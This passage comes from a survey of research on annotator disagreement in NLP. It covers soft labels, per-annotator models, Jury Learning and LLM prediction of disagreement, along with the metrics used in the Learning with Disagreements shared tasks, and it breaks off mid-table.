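In a medical example from Cabitza and colleagues, thirteen experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none of them agreed with the majority on more than 89% of the cases. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that the majority label represented everybody poorly. But a diagnosis should be judged by whether it is correct, even if it represents the experts' opinions poorly. If 13 radiologists made independent errors and each was right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority would be right about 99.9% of the time, and each of them would still disagree with it on about 15%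 of the images. Low agreement with the majority is therefore what one would expect if the vote were correcting individual errors. Split votes would still help to identify difficult images, but each image would have a single true answer, so there would be no minority viewpoint to protect.

The experiments from 2005 to 2020, especially ChaosNLI's repeated trial, were good evidence that disagreement is informative. They were weaker evidence that some tasks have no single true label, because a shared mistake can also produce a stable split among annotators.

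Fleisig and colleagues also point out that a true label can be missing for two reasons. The task may be underspecified, so that annotators answer different questions, or annotators may understand the question and still hold different opinions. They cite an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues (2023) in which some annotators judged whether an outfit matched a description and others judged whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to find a violation than to find the features that would constitute one. A team that doesn't specify which question it is asking will get a mixture of answers. Clearer instructions could remove that kind of disagreement, but not disagreement about what a dress code should forbid.

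The claim about performance depends on which labels researchers use to score a model. If they use gold labels, correctly predicting Carla's dissent counts as an error, but if they use individuals' own labels, a model that ignores differences between individuals is unlikely to score well. Frenda and colleagues report that Kumar and colleagues (2021) surveyed 17,280 people in the United States about toxic comments, and that tuning a classifier to individual annotators improved its accuracy on their own labels by 86% on average. This is evidence for personalization, but it doesn't show whether such data would improve moderation on a site that applies one rule to everybody.

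The founding texts' case for better performance was weaker than their tone suggests. Basile and colleagues say research "already shows" better training performance. A year later, Plank judged that learning directly from unaggregated labels had shown more promise for images than for language, and called the evidence scarce. Plank also classes several successful methods as regularization, which keeps a model from becoming too confident in its training labels. Regularization could improve performance even if the outvoted annotators were wrong.

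### Whom the majority label represents

Testing the claim about minorities requires data that record who gave each label. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, reanalyzed three such datasets. They calculated the majority label for each item, and then each annotator's kappa with the majority labels on the items they had annotated.

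| Dataset | Annotators | Items | Average labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 18 | 27,665 | 3.1 |
| Emotion | 82 | 58,011 | 3.6 |
| Sentiment | 1,481 | 14,071 | 4.2 |

The emotion data provided six of the eight tasks, one for each of six basic emotions. For joy, most annotators agreed with the majority about as much as one another. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement with the majority.

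Annotators could choose among 28 emotions, so most comments will not carry the label "disgust", and kappa tends to be low for uncommon labels. In the sentiment data, each person labeled only 40 items on average. By a rough calculation, if every annotator's underlying kappa were 0.4, about a quarter of them would still score below 0.3 on 40 items by chance. The real scores spread more widely than chance alone would explain, so some annotators do differ from the majority more than others, but the count of 450 exaggerates how many. On the other hand, each majority came from only three or four people, including the annotator being scored, which inflates everyone's measured agreement.

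Prabhakaran and colleagues recognize that annotators may score low because they were careless or misunderstood the task. They therefore tested whether scores differed between social groups, using the sentiment data, in which annotators had stated their race, gender and politics. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and politics were not significant. Moderates averaged 0.42, conservatives 0.40 and liberals 0.38.

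The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was 0.26 for White annotators and 0.27 for Black annotators. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, a randomly chosen White annotator will agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The published test statistics also imply about 2,390 scores, more than the number of annotators in the dataset, which makes the p-value hard to trust. Fleisig and colleagues later cite this work for "disproportionately high agreement with white annotators", which makes the result sound larger than it was.

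The study also could not test the groups most likely to be outvoted. Prabhakaran and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 50 members, which excluded two Middle Eastern annotators, four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander annotators and one nonbinary annotator. No statistical method can separate a group's view from the views of a few individuals in groups this small. Smaller datasets built to study perspectives have the same problem. Frenda and colleagues describe ArMIS, an Arabic dataset whose creators attribute disagreements about misogyny to annotators' religious beliefs. But it had only three annotators, who will have differed in many other ways.

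What the study establishes more firmly is how much a dataset's format limits later research. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four formats:

1. The gold label only.
2. The soft label.
3. Each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier.
4. Each annotator's labels with information about the person.

If three Muslim immigrants call a tweet about immigration hateful and three other people call it harmless, the soft label is 50–50. It is also 50–50 if two of the immigrants and one of the others call it hateful and the rest call it harmless. Only the fourth format distinguishes division between the groups from division within them. Basile and colleagues call the first pattern polarization, following Akhtar and colleagues, who measure it by comparing agreement within groups to agreement between them.

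Prabhakaran and colleagues advise dataset developers to release every annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and let the data's users decide whether to aggregate them. They also ask developers to share annotators' social and demographic information where they can do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited annotators and assigned items to them. This advice is easier to defend than the broad claim about minorities, because whether majority vote misrepresents a group will vary by task, and nobody can check this for a dataset without the individual labels.

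### Whose perspectives, and who decides

The most detailed criticism comes from researchers who broadly support the program. Fleisig and colleagues agree that an annotator far from the average is biased only in the statistical sense, and may know more than the others. A member of the community that a post attacks, for example, might recognize an insult the others miss. But they think perspectivists rely too heavily on demographic categories. They cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2023), who found that gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each modeled separately, did little to predict disagreement about hate speech. They also describe research in which race helped to predict people's labels but gender and education did not, while social media habits and opinions about whether toxic content is a problem helped a great deal.

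Translation can also affect labels. Some "errors" by Venezuelan image annotators arose because the Spanish and English words for the same object cover slightly different things. A dataset that records only annotators' age, gender and race would not reveal that cause.

Keeping every label also leaves out the views of people who never gave one. Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, are younger and more often white than the population of the United States, so a soft label from them accurately records the views of an unrepresentative group. Platforms often let one person label as many items as they like, so a few prolific workers can dominate the data. In the hate speech data that Prabhakaran and colleagues used, 18 people produced 86,529 labels, or about 4,800 each. Fleisig and colleagues recommend using large pools, capping the number of labels per person, and deliberately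 recruiting the groups whose views the project needs.

Quality control becomes harder once low agreement stops being a reason to reject someone's work. Both Plank and Cabitza et al. treat separating errors from real differences as an open problem. Teams can partly address it by including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, as ChaosNLI's team did, or by giving annotators the same item twice. If an annotator contradicts herself as often as she contradicts a colleague, there is little reason to think that the two hold different views. Control items detect inattention, but they are weaker evidence about hard items, which even an attentive person may misread.

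Someone must also decide which differences to preserve, and that depends on what the labels are for. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of a painting of a bird, which might reasonably be labeled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". The limits are far less obvious for hate speech. A team that keeps every label to avoid the question has still made a choice, and other people will find that choice hard to identify or challenge. Röttger and colleagues had by then proposed that teams decide in advance whether they want annotators' own judgments or the application of a rule. Fleisig and colleagues add that projects range from democratic ones, where every member of a community should count, to expert-driven ones, where it would be foolish to poll people with no medical training. They count personal experience as expertise, so a project about slurs might give extra weight to the people the slurs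 target.

Personalized models don't avoid the decision. Explaining physics differently to a child and a graduate student is harmless, but a model that adapts to each user's beliefs could support misinformation the user already accepts. Fleisig and colleagues see more promise in outputs that satisfy several people at once. If one annotator prefers an answer because it is concise and another prefers a different answer because it is free of prejudice, a model could produce an answer that is both. This works when people value different but compatible things, but it won't help a moderator who must either remove the tweet about the Greens or leave it up.

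### Working conditions and truth

Valette, a researcher at the Inalco language institute in Paris, objects that perspectivists present their program as ethical while leaving the work of annotation as it was. Annotation follows the industrial division of labor, with a project manager who designs the task, a curator who supervises, and annotators who process small pieces of text without seeing the whole. The work is repetitive, solitary and badly paid, and it can expose people to a stream of abuse. According to Valette, the Manifesto mentions pay only in a footnote.

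Perspectivists can answer that these conditions are just as bad when a team takes a majority vote. But their program may add to the burden, because raising the number of annotators from 3 to 12 means four times as many people must read each hateful post. If a team wants the views of the people these posts attack, those people will do more of the reading. Fleisig and colleagues share this concern and note that the targeted groups may get no better service in return. They also see a conflict between collecting more detailed information about annotators and protecting their privacy.

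Bad working conditions could also affect the data. Valette points out that a tired or anxious annotator may label differently, so some of the variation that perspectivists value may come from how arduous the work is. Basile and colleagues had already accepted that conditions can affect labels when they named context as a source of disagreement. It would be a mistake to preserve such variation as a perspective. Demographic information cannot reveal it, but having the same people repeat the labeling at different times of day could.

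Valette's other main objection is that perspectivists confuse sincerity with truth. An honest label records what an annotator thinks about a text, which is a fact about the annotator. Aroyo and Welty went further and called their approach a "new theory of truth", although Valette observes that only one of their seven myths concerns truth and the rest concern method. The criticism is fair to their most sweeping statements but less fair to Basile and colleagues, who argue that many cases have more than one correct answer, but also that a single correct answer may exist and be hard to identify when annotators disagree. Neither claim makes truth a matter of opinion. Valette also connects relativism about truth with pseudoscience and totalitarianism, which adds little to the case against perspectivist datasets, and concedes that perspectivists don't offer alternative scientific truths.

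Valette wants researchers to spend more effort on choosing and documenting texts and less on small labeling tasks. Annotators could study all the tweets of a person known for hateful posts instead of judging isolated ones, which would give them more context and some distance from the content. Projects could also use texts that come with labels, such as reviews with star ratings. These ideas are sensible for some purposes, but a star rating is still a sincere opinion, and it is only the writer's, so it cannot show how readers differ. People who post abuse also rarely label it as such.

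### How far the field has adopted the program

Frenda and colleagues describe their survey of perspectivist work in NLP as the first. For about six months in 2022, researchers sent them papers and datasets in response to the online manifesto. They added material from the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks and 15 papers from the first NLPerspectives workshop, held that year. They kept 37 of the resulting 40 publications. Many of the papers came from people who had answered a call for perspectivist work, so the survey describes a small community and cannot be used to estimate what share of NLP research follows perspectivist advice.

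The survey lists 21 entries for datasets with individual labels. Eleven concern hate speech or other abusive language, and 17 are wholly or partly in English. Only seven include any information about the annotators, and one of those seven includes only whether they were native speakers of English. Researchers have begun to follow the advice to publish individual labels, but two-thirds of these entries, all from sympathetic sources, lack the details needed to test whether majority votes disadvantage a group.

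Testing has changed more slowly. Plank observed in 2022 that most papers introducing new methods for learning from variation still evaluated them against gold labels. Two years later Fleisig and colleagues made the same complaint. Their explanation was that a model usually has to give one answer, and researchers have no accepted way to grade that answer except by comparing it with the majority's.

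The *3rd Workshop on Perspectivist Approaches to NLP* (NLPerspectives) took place in Turin in May 2024, with proceedings edited by Abercrombie, Basile and colleagues (2024). The 4th was co-located with EMNLP 2025, one of the field's main conferences, and received part of its funding from Amazon Science.

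## 2021 to 2026: training models on disagreement

Suppose five people label the tweet about the Greens. Ana, Ben and Dev call it hateful, and Carla and Eva do not. A majority vote reduces their answers to one label, "hateful", and ordinary training then pushes the model's probability for that label toward 1. Researchers have developed three main ways to train on all five answers. These methods don't need to assume, as the Dawid and Skene model does, that the votes are noisy reports of one true label.

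| Training method | What the training data hold for the tweet | What a well-trained model gives for it |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Hateful" | "Hateful", probability near 1 |
| Soft label | 60% hateful, 40% not | "Hateful", probability near 0.6 |
| One output per annotator | Five labels, one for each person's output | Yes, yes, yes, no, no, and a guess for every other annotator |
| Annotator vectors | Five pairs of a person and a label | A guess for every annotator, from which the user can choose whose to count |

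### Soft labels as training targets

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that measures how far the model's probabilities are from their target. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy:

L = −Σ p_c log q_c

Here p_c is the target for label c, q_c is the model's probability for that label, and the sum runs over all labels. With a majority vote, the target is 1 for "hateful" and 0 for "not hateful", so the loss on the tweet is −log q, where q is the model's probability for "hateful". With the soft label, the loss is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.6. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.95 cuts the majority-vote loss from 0.51 to 0.05 but raises the soft-label loss from 0.67 to 1.23.

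Copying the tweet five times, three times as "hateful" and twice as "not hateful", gives exactly five times the soft-label loss, so it trains the model toward the same answer. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) studies another equivalent method, which draws one vote at random on each pass through the data. The tweet then counts as hateful in about 60% of the passes, and the average update to the model is the same as with the soft label. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) cites a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels and one copy per vote outperformed more complex approaches.

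In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on three datasets, once with majority labels and once with soft labels, to compare the two directly. They measured accuracy against the majority label and the KL divergence between the distribution of annotators' labels and the model's predicted probabilities, which is zero when the two distributions match.

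| Dataset (annotators per item) | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI (100) | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of texts (6.7) | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
| Photos, many of them ambiguous (50) | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Soft labels improved accuracy on ChaosNLI but made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two datasets. On all three, they brought the model's probabilities closer to the share of annotators who chose each label. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but by their own figures the reduction was 32% for the photos, 13% for ChaosNLI and 16% for politeness, an average of 20%.

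The comparison also favors soft labels because training on them minimizes a loss that differs from KL divergence only by a constant. A model trained on majority labels could score badly only because it is too confident about everything, which developers can correct without hiring more annotators. The standard correction is label smoothing, which replaces the 1 and 0 of every gold label with something like 0.9 and 0.1. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) compared five versions of label smoothing with soft labels, using the votes of 100 annotators per item as the reference. The best version reached a KL divergence of 0.175, against 0.136 for soft labels. The gap was wider in the correlation between the model's uncertainty about each item and the annotators' disagreement about it, which was 0.643 for soft labels and between 0.446 and 0.489 for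 the smoothed versions. Soft labels carry information about which items divide people, which smoothing does not add because it lowers confidence on every item by the same rule.

A team that collects soft labels usually has to collect new votes, and the new majority may be more accurate than the old label, so an apparent gain from soft labels may come from better majority labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separated the two effects on images by training models on the original labels, then on the new majority labels, then on the soft labels. On the more ambiguous of its two datasets, soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy beyond the effect of the new majority labels.

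Some developers need a single answer and want the soft label only as an aid to training. For them, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Black & White*, gave a model two outputs on a shared base and added their losses:

L = −log q(gold label) + D(soft label, q′)

The main output q learns the gold label, the auxiliary output q′ learns the soft label, and D is a measure of difference such as KL divergence. On the tweet, training pushes the main output toward "hateful" and the auxiliary output toward a divided answer, and the test scores only the main output. The auxiliary task raised accuracy from 85.7% to as much as 86.8% at part-of-speech tagging, and from 73.6% to as much as 77.1% at judging whether a word stem belongs to a word. On the stem task, the F1 score fell with two of the three versions of D, although Fornaciari and colleagues conclude that their method always improves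 performance.

In these tests the gold labels came from a different source than the votes, so the auxiliary output might have helped simply by supplying extra information. Fornaciari and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment using the majority label from those same votes as the main target. Tagging accuracy still rose, from 75.2% to 76.0%. They suspect that the soft labels act as regularization by reducing overconfidence on ambiguous items.

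KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, but Fornaciari and colleagues tried both orders and found no significant difference. Singh and colleagues reject the inverse order because they say its best answer puts all the probability on the most popular label. This is a mistake, since both orders reach zero only when the model reproduces the soft label exactly. The two orders penalize errors differently. If a model gives "hateful" a probability of 1, the loss on the tweet is 0.51 with the inverse order and infinite with the standard order.

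### One output per annotator

A soft label of 60% doesn't record that Carla was one of the dissenters. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, kept that information by treating each annotator as a separate task. Their model has a shared encoder, the language model BERT, which turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a small output layer, or head, which turns those numbers into a prediction of that person's label. The loss adds up the errors on all the labels that exist:

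L = Σ_i Σ_j −log q_j(y_ij)

The inner sum runs over the annotators j who labeled item i, and y_ij is the label annotator j gave. For the tweet, the sum has five terms, so the same text trains Carla's head to predict "not hateful" and Ana's to predict "hateful". The tweet doesn't directly train the heads of people who never saw it, though they benefit from any improvement in the encoder.

On a new text, every head makes a prediction. The majority prediction can serve as the final label, and the variance across the predictions can serve as a measure of uncertainty. A three-to-two split has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, close to the maximum of 0.25.

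The main test used the hate speech data with 18 annotators that the same three researchers had reanalyzed in their work on majority votes. They scored the models against the majority label:

| Model | F1 | Minutes to train |
|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder with a head for each annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

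Taking the vote after training therefore predicted the majority better than taking it before. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that individuals are more consistent than majorities. Two posts containing the same phrase can get opposite majority labels because different people saw them. Precision, the share of posts flagged as hateful that the majority had also labeled hateful, rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, but recall, the share of hateful posts that the model caught, fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. A platform that worries most about missing hate speech might prefer taking the vote before training.

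The variance among heads also tracked annotators' disagreement better than two standard measures of model uncertainty did. But a model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well, so separate heads are mainly useful when it matters who disagrees.

Results were weaker on the emotion dataset, which has 82 annotators. The heads beat ordinary training on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had labeled fewer than 100 comments, and for rare emotions such as fear, some had no positive examples for their heads to learn from. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better than ordinary training on four emotions, though the two methods' ranges still overlapped.

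### Annotators as vectors, and Jury Learning

A third group of methods describes each annotator with a vector, a short list of numbers that the model learns from that person's labels. A single function predicts each annotator's label from their vector and the text. Annotators who label alike end up with similar vectors, as viewers with similar tastes do in a film recommendation system.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, used this design to let the user of a classifier decide whose judgments count. They trained it on Kumar and colleagues' survey about toxic comments, in which most people had rated only about 20 comments on a scale from 0 to 4. The model combines a representation of the comment, a vector for the annotator and vectors for the groups the annotator belongs to. Because the ratings are numbers, its loss is the squared error, averaged over all pairs of a comment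 i and an annotator j who rated it:

L = average of (predicted rating_ij − actual rating_ij)²

To classify a comment, the user specifies the characteristics of 12 jurors. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts each juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury, and takes the median of the 100 averages. The comment counts as toxic if that median is 1 or more.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Dev are parents and rate the tweet 2, Carla and Eva have no children and rate it 0, and the model predicts the same ratings for everyone else in each group. A jury of seven parents and five non-parents averages 14/12, or 1.17, so the tweet counts as toxic. With five parents and seven non-parents, the average is 0.83, and it doesn't. The software can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict.

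Jury Learning's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on comments that no annotator in the training data had seen, compared with 0.90 for a conventional model, which predicts the same rating for everyone. A version given annotators' groups but not their identities was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from individual labeling histories. The conventional model's error was also much larger for Black annotators (1.12) than for Asian annotators (0.83), and Jury Learning nearly closed that gap (0.65 and 0.62).

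Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members on these juries was 2.9 times the share of non-White annotators in the training data. On average, the juries changed 13.6% of the conventional classifier's decisions. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose decisions changed, compared with 37.2% for the other comments. Some of the changes may not be due to who sat on the jury, because the two systems also differ in how well they predict ratings. In predicting the average rating of the same ten people, one system had an error of 0.27 and the other 0.41.

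The changed decisions also do not show that moderation improved, which would depend on whether the moderators chose the right jurors. Gordon and colleagues warn that a user can exclude a relevant group on purpose or choose jurors who share a prejudice, and that a platform may blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They recommend that organizations publish the composition of their juries. The simulated jurors do not deliberate, so one juror's judgment cannot change in response to another's.

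### Pooling

The three approaches differ in how much they share information across annotators, which statisticians call pooling. Complete pooling uses one set of parameters for everyone, as in majority-vote training. With no pooling, the model learns about each annotator only from that person's own labels. Partial pooling starts from what annotators have in common and adjusts for each person as far as their labels justify.

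Suppose annotators call 10% of posts hateful overall, and a newcomer has labeled five posts and called two of them hateful. Without pooling, the estimate of the newcomer's rate is 40%, and with complete pooling it is 10%. A simple form of partial pooling adds 20 imaginary posts, two of them labeled hateful to match the average rate, to each person's record. The newcomer's estimate is then (2 + 2) / (5 + 20) = 16%. For someone who has called 200 of 500 posts hateful, the same rule gives 202 / 520, or 39%. The newcomer's estimate stays closer to the average because it rests on only five labels, while the experienced annotator's stays close to their own rate. In practice, the model learns from the data how strongly to pull estimates toward the average.

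In most crowdsourced datasets, each annotator has only a few labels, like the newcomer. An output layer that turns BERT's 768 numbers into two probabilities has about 1,500 parameters, and 20 labels are too few to determine them. Jury Learning stores only 32 numbers per annotator and learns the function that interprets them from everyone's labels. In their survey, Xu and Jurgens find that most existing methods use partial pooling and that it has been the most successful approach, partly because it works with sparse labels and can extend to new annotators. Their categories are rough, though. Xu and Jurgens count models with a shared encoder and separate heads as partially pooled, but they list the model of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, which has that design, as unpooled.

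*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one output for each group. This performed better than both majority-vote training and individual modeling, and it needs fewer outputs than individual modeling. But an annotator whose views fit no group will have little influence on any output.

### Overconfidence after majority-vote training

In June 2026 Muhumuza and colleagues ran the most direct test of these methods on contested items, with discouraging results. They trained three BERT models on HateXplain, the dataset in which many disputes are over whether a post is "hateful" or "offensive". One model learned from majority labels and another from soft labels. The third had 106 heads, one for each annotator with at least 50 training posts, and averaged the heads' probabilities.

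| | Majority labels | Soft labels | Annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts with the majority label "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong about a hateful/offensive dispute | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

After majority-vote training, the model gave its wrong answers on these disputes an average probability of 0.71. With annotator heads, it was much less confident but also less accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method can repair the labels and that the problem has to be fixed earlier, for example by having annotators rate harm from 1 to 5.

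The accuracy figures only weakly support that conclusion, because they still measure agreement with the majority label. When three annotators split two to one on a post, one picked at random would match the majority only 67% of the time. The confidence figures are more informative, but they cover only the model's errors, and averaging 106 heads that disagree will tend to lower confidence on every post, including those the model gets right.

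Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one boundary in one dataset with one family of models. They suggest that reward models may be overconfident in the same way, but they did not test any. They also could not try Jury Learning, because HateXplain has no information about its annotators' backgrounds.

Evidence from other data also suggests that conventional methods misjudge confidence on items that divide annotators. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) examined temperature scaling, a common correction that adjusts all of a trained model's confidence levels by a single factor. It compared the model's probability for its top answer with the share of annotators who chose that answer. In all three combinations of dataset and model, the error grew steadily as annotators disagreed more, and on ChaosNLI it was between 19 and 25 percentage points. One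 remedy the paper tested was fitting the factor to soft labels instead of majority labels.

### Predicting disagreement without training on it

Every method so far needs several labels per item, which most datasets lack. Large language models are trained on a lot of human argument, so they might be able to estimate how people would disagree about an item without those labels.

Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared models tuned with human feedback, which they ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, to models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The models had 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

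A model could either output the percentage of annotators who would say yes or output the most likely human label ten times, with the share of yes answers used as the prediction. The percentage was closer to the annotators' actual split in over 90% of comparisons. This is unsurprising, because when annotators split three to two, a perfect model would output the majority label all ten times and so predict unanimity.

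For a harder test, Ni and colleagues selected items with close votes. The figures below are the gap between the predicted and actual share of yes votes, averaged over their five datasets, for models given no examples in the prompt. The last row is for a small model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of items with several human labels each.

| Method | Average gap on closely divided items |
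|---|---|
| Tuned with human feedback, no reasoning | 0.26 |
| Tuned with human feedback, step-by-step reasoning | 0.21 |
| Trained to reason on checkable problems | 0.25 |
| Small model trained on human votes (ModernBERT) | 0.16 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped the models tuned with human feedback. The specialized reasoning models beat their counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on these items, and longer reasoning rarely helped them. In a sample of 40 posts, Ni and colleagues found that the reasoning models' output usually focused on the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them alike, while the other models' output addressed people's different backgrounds.

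None of the language models' averages is good. The minority on these items was always between a third and a half, so a program that answered "50%" every time would be off by at most 0.17, though it would do badly on ordinary items, where most people agree. On a random sample of chatbot preferences, the language models did better than the small trained models. Their best correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was a low 0.23, but the small models' correlations were close to zero.

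Ni and colleagues compared models with different training, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the probabilities that seven reasoning models gave to each answer on ChaosNLI items, before and after reasoning. The probabilities moved closer to the shares of the 100 annotators who chose each answer in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy was less predictable, and on MNLI items it fell for five of the seven models.

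Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning written by another model. The choice of text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy. It explained at most 22% of the variation in how far a model's probabilities were from the shares of annotators who chose each answer, while the choice of model reading the text explained 68% to 83%. They conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little influence on how a model divides the remaining probability.

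The 99% may be less remarkable than it seems, because the conclusion usually comes at the end of the reasoning, and a model that reads "the answer is neutral" will mostly answer "neutral". On SNLI items, the text explained 44% of the variation in accuracy when models saw the first nine-tenths of it, and 99% when they saw the end. The share was small for the other measure because the texts differed little in their effect. Nearly all of them brought the probabilities closer to the human split, whichever model had written them.

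Both studies used open models from 2025 or earlier, so stronger models may predict disagreement better. However, size alone did not reliably help in Ni and colleagues' tests. Larger models predicted the majority label better in 87% of settings, but predicted the split on closely divided items better in only 57%.

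## 2021 to 2025: soft-label scoring and the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks

Researchers who compare these training methods first have to decide what counts as a good prediction. In 2021, 2023 and 2025, a group that includes Plank and Poesio ran shared tasks called Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), so that teams could test their methods on the same data with the same metrics. The organizers published training data, teams built systems, and the organizers scored each system on test items whose labels they had held back. The organizers changed the scoring each time.

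### How to score a prediction on a divided item

In the earlier example, Ana, Ben and Dev call the tweet hateful and Carla and Eva do not. Suppose one model gives "hateful" a probability of 100% and another gives it 45%. Measured against the majority label, the first model is right and the second is wrong, although the second is much closer to the annotators' 60–40 split. The majority label would also flip if Ana changed her mind.

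In *SemEval-2023 Task 11*, Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues (2023) grouped the test items of the second LeWiDi by how much the annotators agreed and checked the predictions of 14 of the best systems. On items where between 40% and 60% of annotators chose each label, the systems' labels were wrong 46% of the time, hardly better than random guessing. Some of the gold labels were also random, because the organizers had picked the "majority" label at random when an item's votes tied.

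Soft scores compare the model's probabilities with the annotators' votes. One is cross-entropy, which also serves as a loss in training. Another is Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the share p_c of annotators who chose each label c and the model's probability q_c for it:

Manhattan distance = Σ |p_c − q_c|

Lower is better for both scores. For the tweet, they give:

| Prediction (hateful / not) | Matches the majority label | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy |
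|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | Yes | 0.8 | infinite |
| 99 / 1 | Yes | 0.78 | 1.85 |
| 60 / 40 | Yes | 0 | 0.67 |
| 50 / 50 | Tie | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| 45 / 55 | No | 0.3 | 0.72 |

The cross-entropy penalty for false certainty has no upper limit. For an item with a 60–40 vote split, raising the predicted probability of the majority label from 99% to 99.9% increases the cross-entropy from 1.85 to 2.76. A perfect prediction for the same item still scores 0.67, and a 50–50 prediction scores only 0.02 more. The lowest possible score is 0 for a unanimous item and 0.69 for an evenly divided one, so average scores from two datasets are not comparable unless their annotators disagree to the same extent. The organizers acknowledged this in 2023. In 2024, Rizzi and colleagues described several counterintuitive properties of cross-entropy and recommended Manhattan or Euclidean distance for yes-or-no tasks.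 *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as the reason for replacing cross-entropy in the third edition.

The change had a drawback, because Manhattan distance can reward a model for predicting that a small minority does not exist. Suppose that 10% of people would call a post hateful, and five people chosen at random label it. A model that predicts the true 10% will have an average distance of 0.24 from the panel's votes. If it predicts 0% instead, the average distance falls to 0.20, because most panels of five will include nobody who calls the post hateful. Average cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when the model predicts the true share.

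Manhattan distance also ignores the order of labels on a rating scale. In one LeWiDi item, Steve says "hi" as you enter a room, and you answer "hi". Four annotators rated how sarcastic the answer is on a scale from 1 to 6, and chose 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that puts all its probability on 4 has a Manhattan distance of 2, and so does a model that puts it all on 6. Wasserstein distance separates them. It is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, where effort means the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves:

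- from 4: 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.25
- from 6: 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 3 = 4.25

None of these scores depends on who gave which label. The per-annotator error rate does. It is the share of annotators whose label the model gets wrong:

error rate = (1/a) Σ |t_k − p_k|

Here a is the number of annotators, t_k is the label that annotator k gave (1 or 0), and p_k is the model's prediction for that person. The error rate is one minus the average accuracy that Basile and colleagues proposed in 2021. If a model predicts "hateful" for everyone, its error rate on the tweet is 0.4. If it predicts "hateful" for Ana, Carla and Eva and "not hateful" for Ben and Dev, the predicted proportions match the annotators' and the Manhattan distance is 0, but the error rate is 0.8. On rating scales, LeWiDi divides the difference between each annotator's rating and the prediction by the range of the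 scale, so an error of one point on the six-point sarcasm scale counts as 0.2.

### 2021: one team submits

The first LeWiDi was part of SemEval, a yearly series of competitions in language processing. *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes five datasets, chosen for their variety. Annotators had tagged parts of speech in tweets, judged whether a noun phrase refers to something already mentioned, picked the funnier of two short texts, and classified two sets of images. The average number of annotators per item ranged from 2.5 for photos of outdoor scenes to 51 for a set of tiny images. The organizers scored systems by F1 against gold labels and by cross-entropy against soft labels.

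More than 100 groups signed up, but only one, UOR, submitted predictions for the final test. Two others told the organizers they had failed to develop a new method. The organizers later suspected that their baselines, which were close to the best models of the time, had discouraged teams, or that few teams knew both language processing and computer vision.

The baselines turned out to be the most useful result. On four datasets, Uma and colleagues trained the same model once on majority labels and once on soft labels made from the same votes:

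| Task | F1, majority labels | F1, soft labels | Cross-entropy, majority labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
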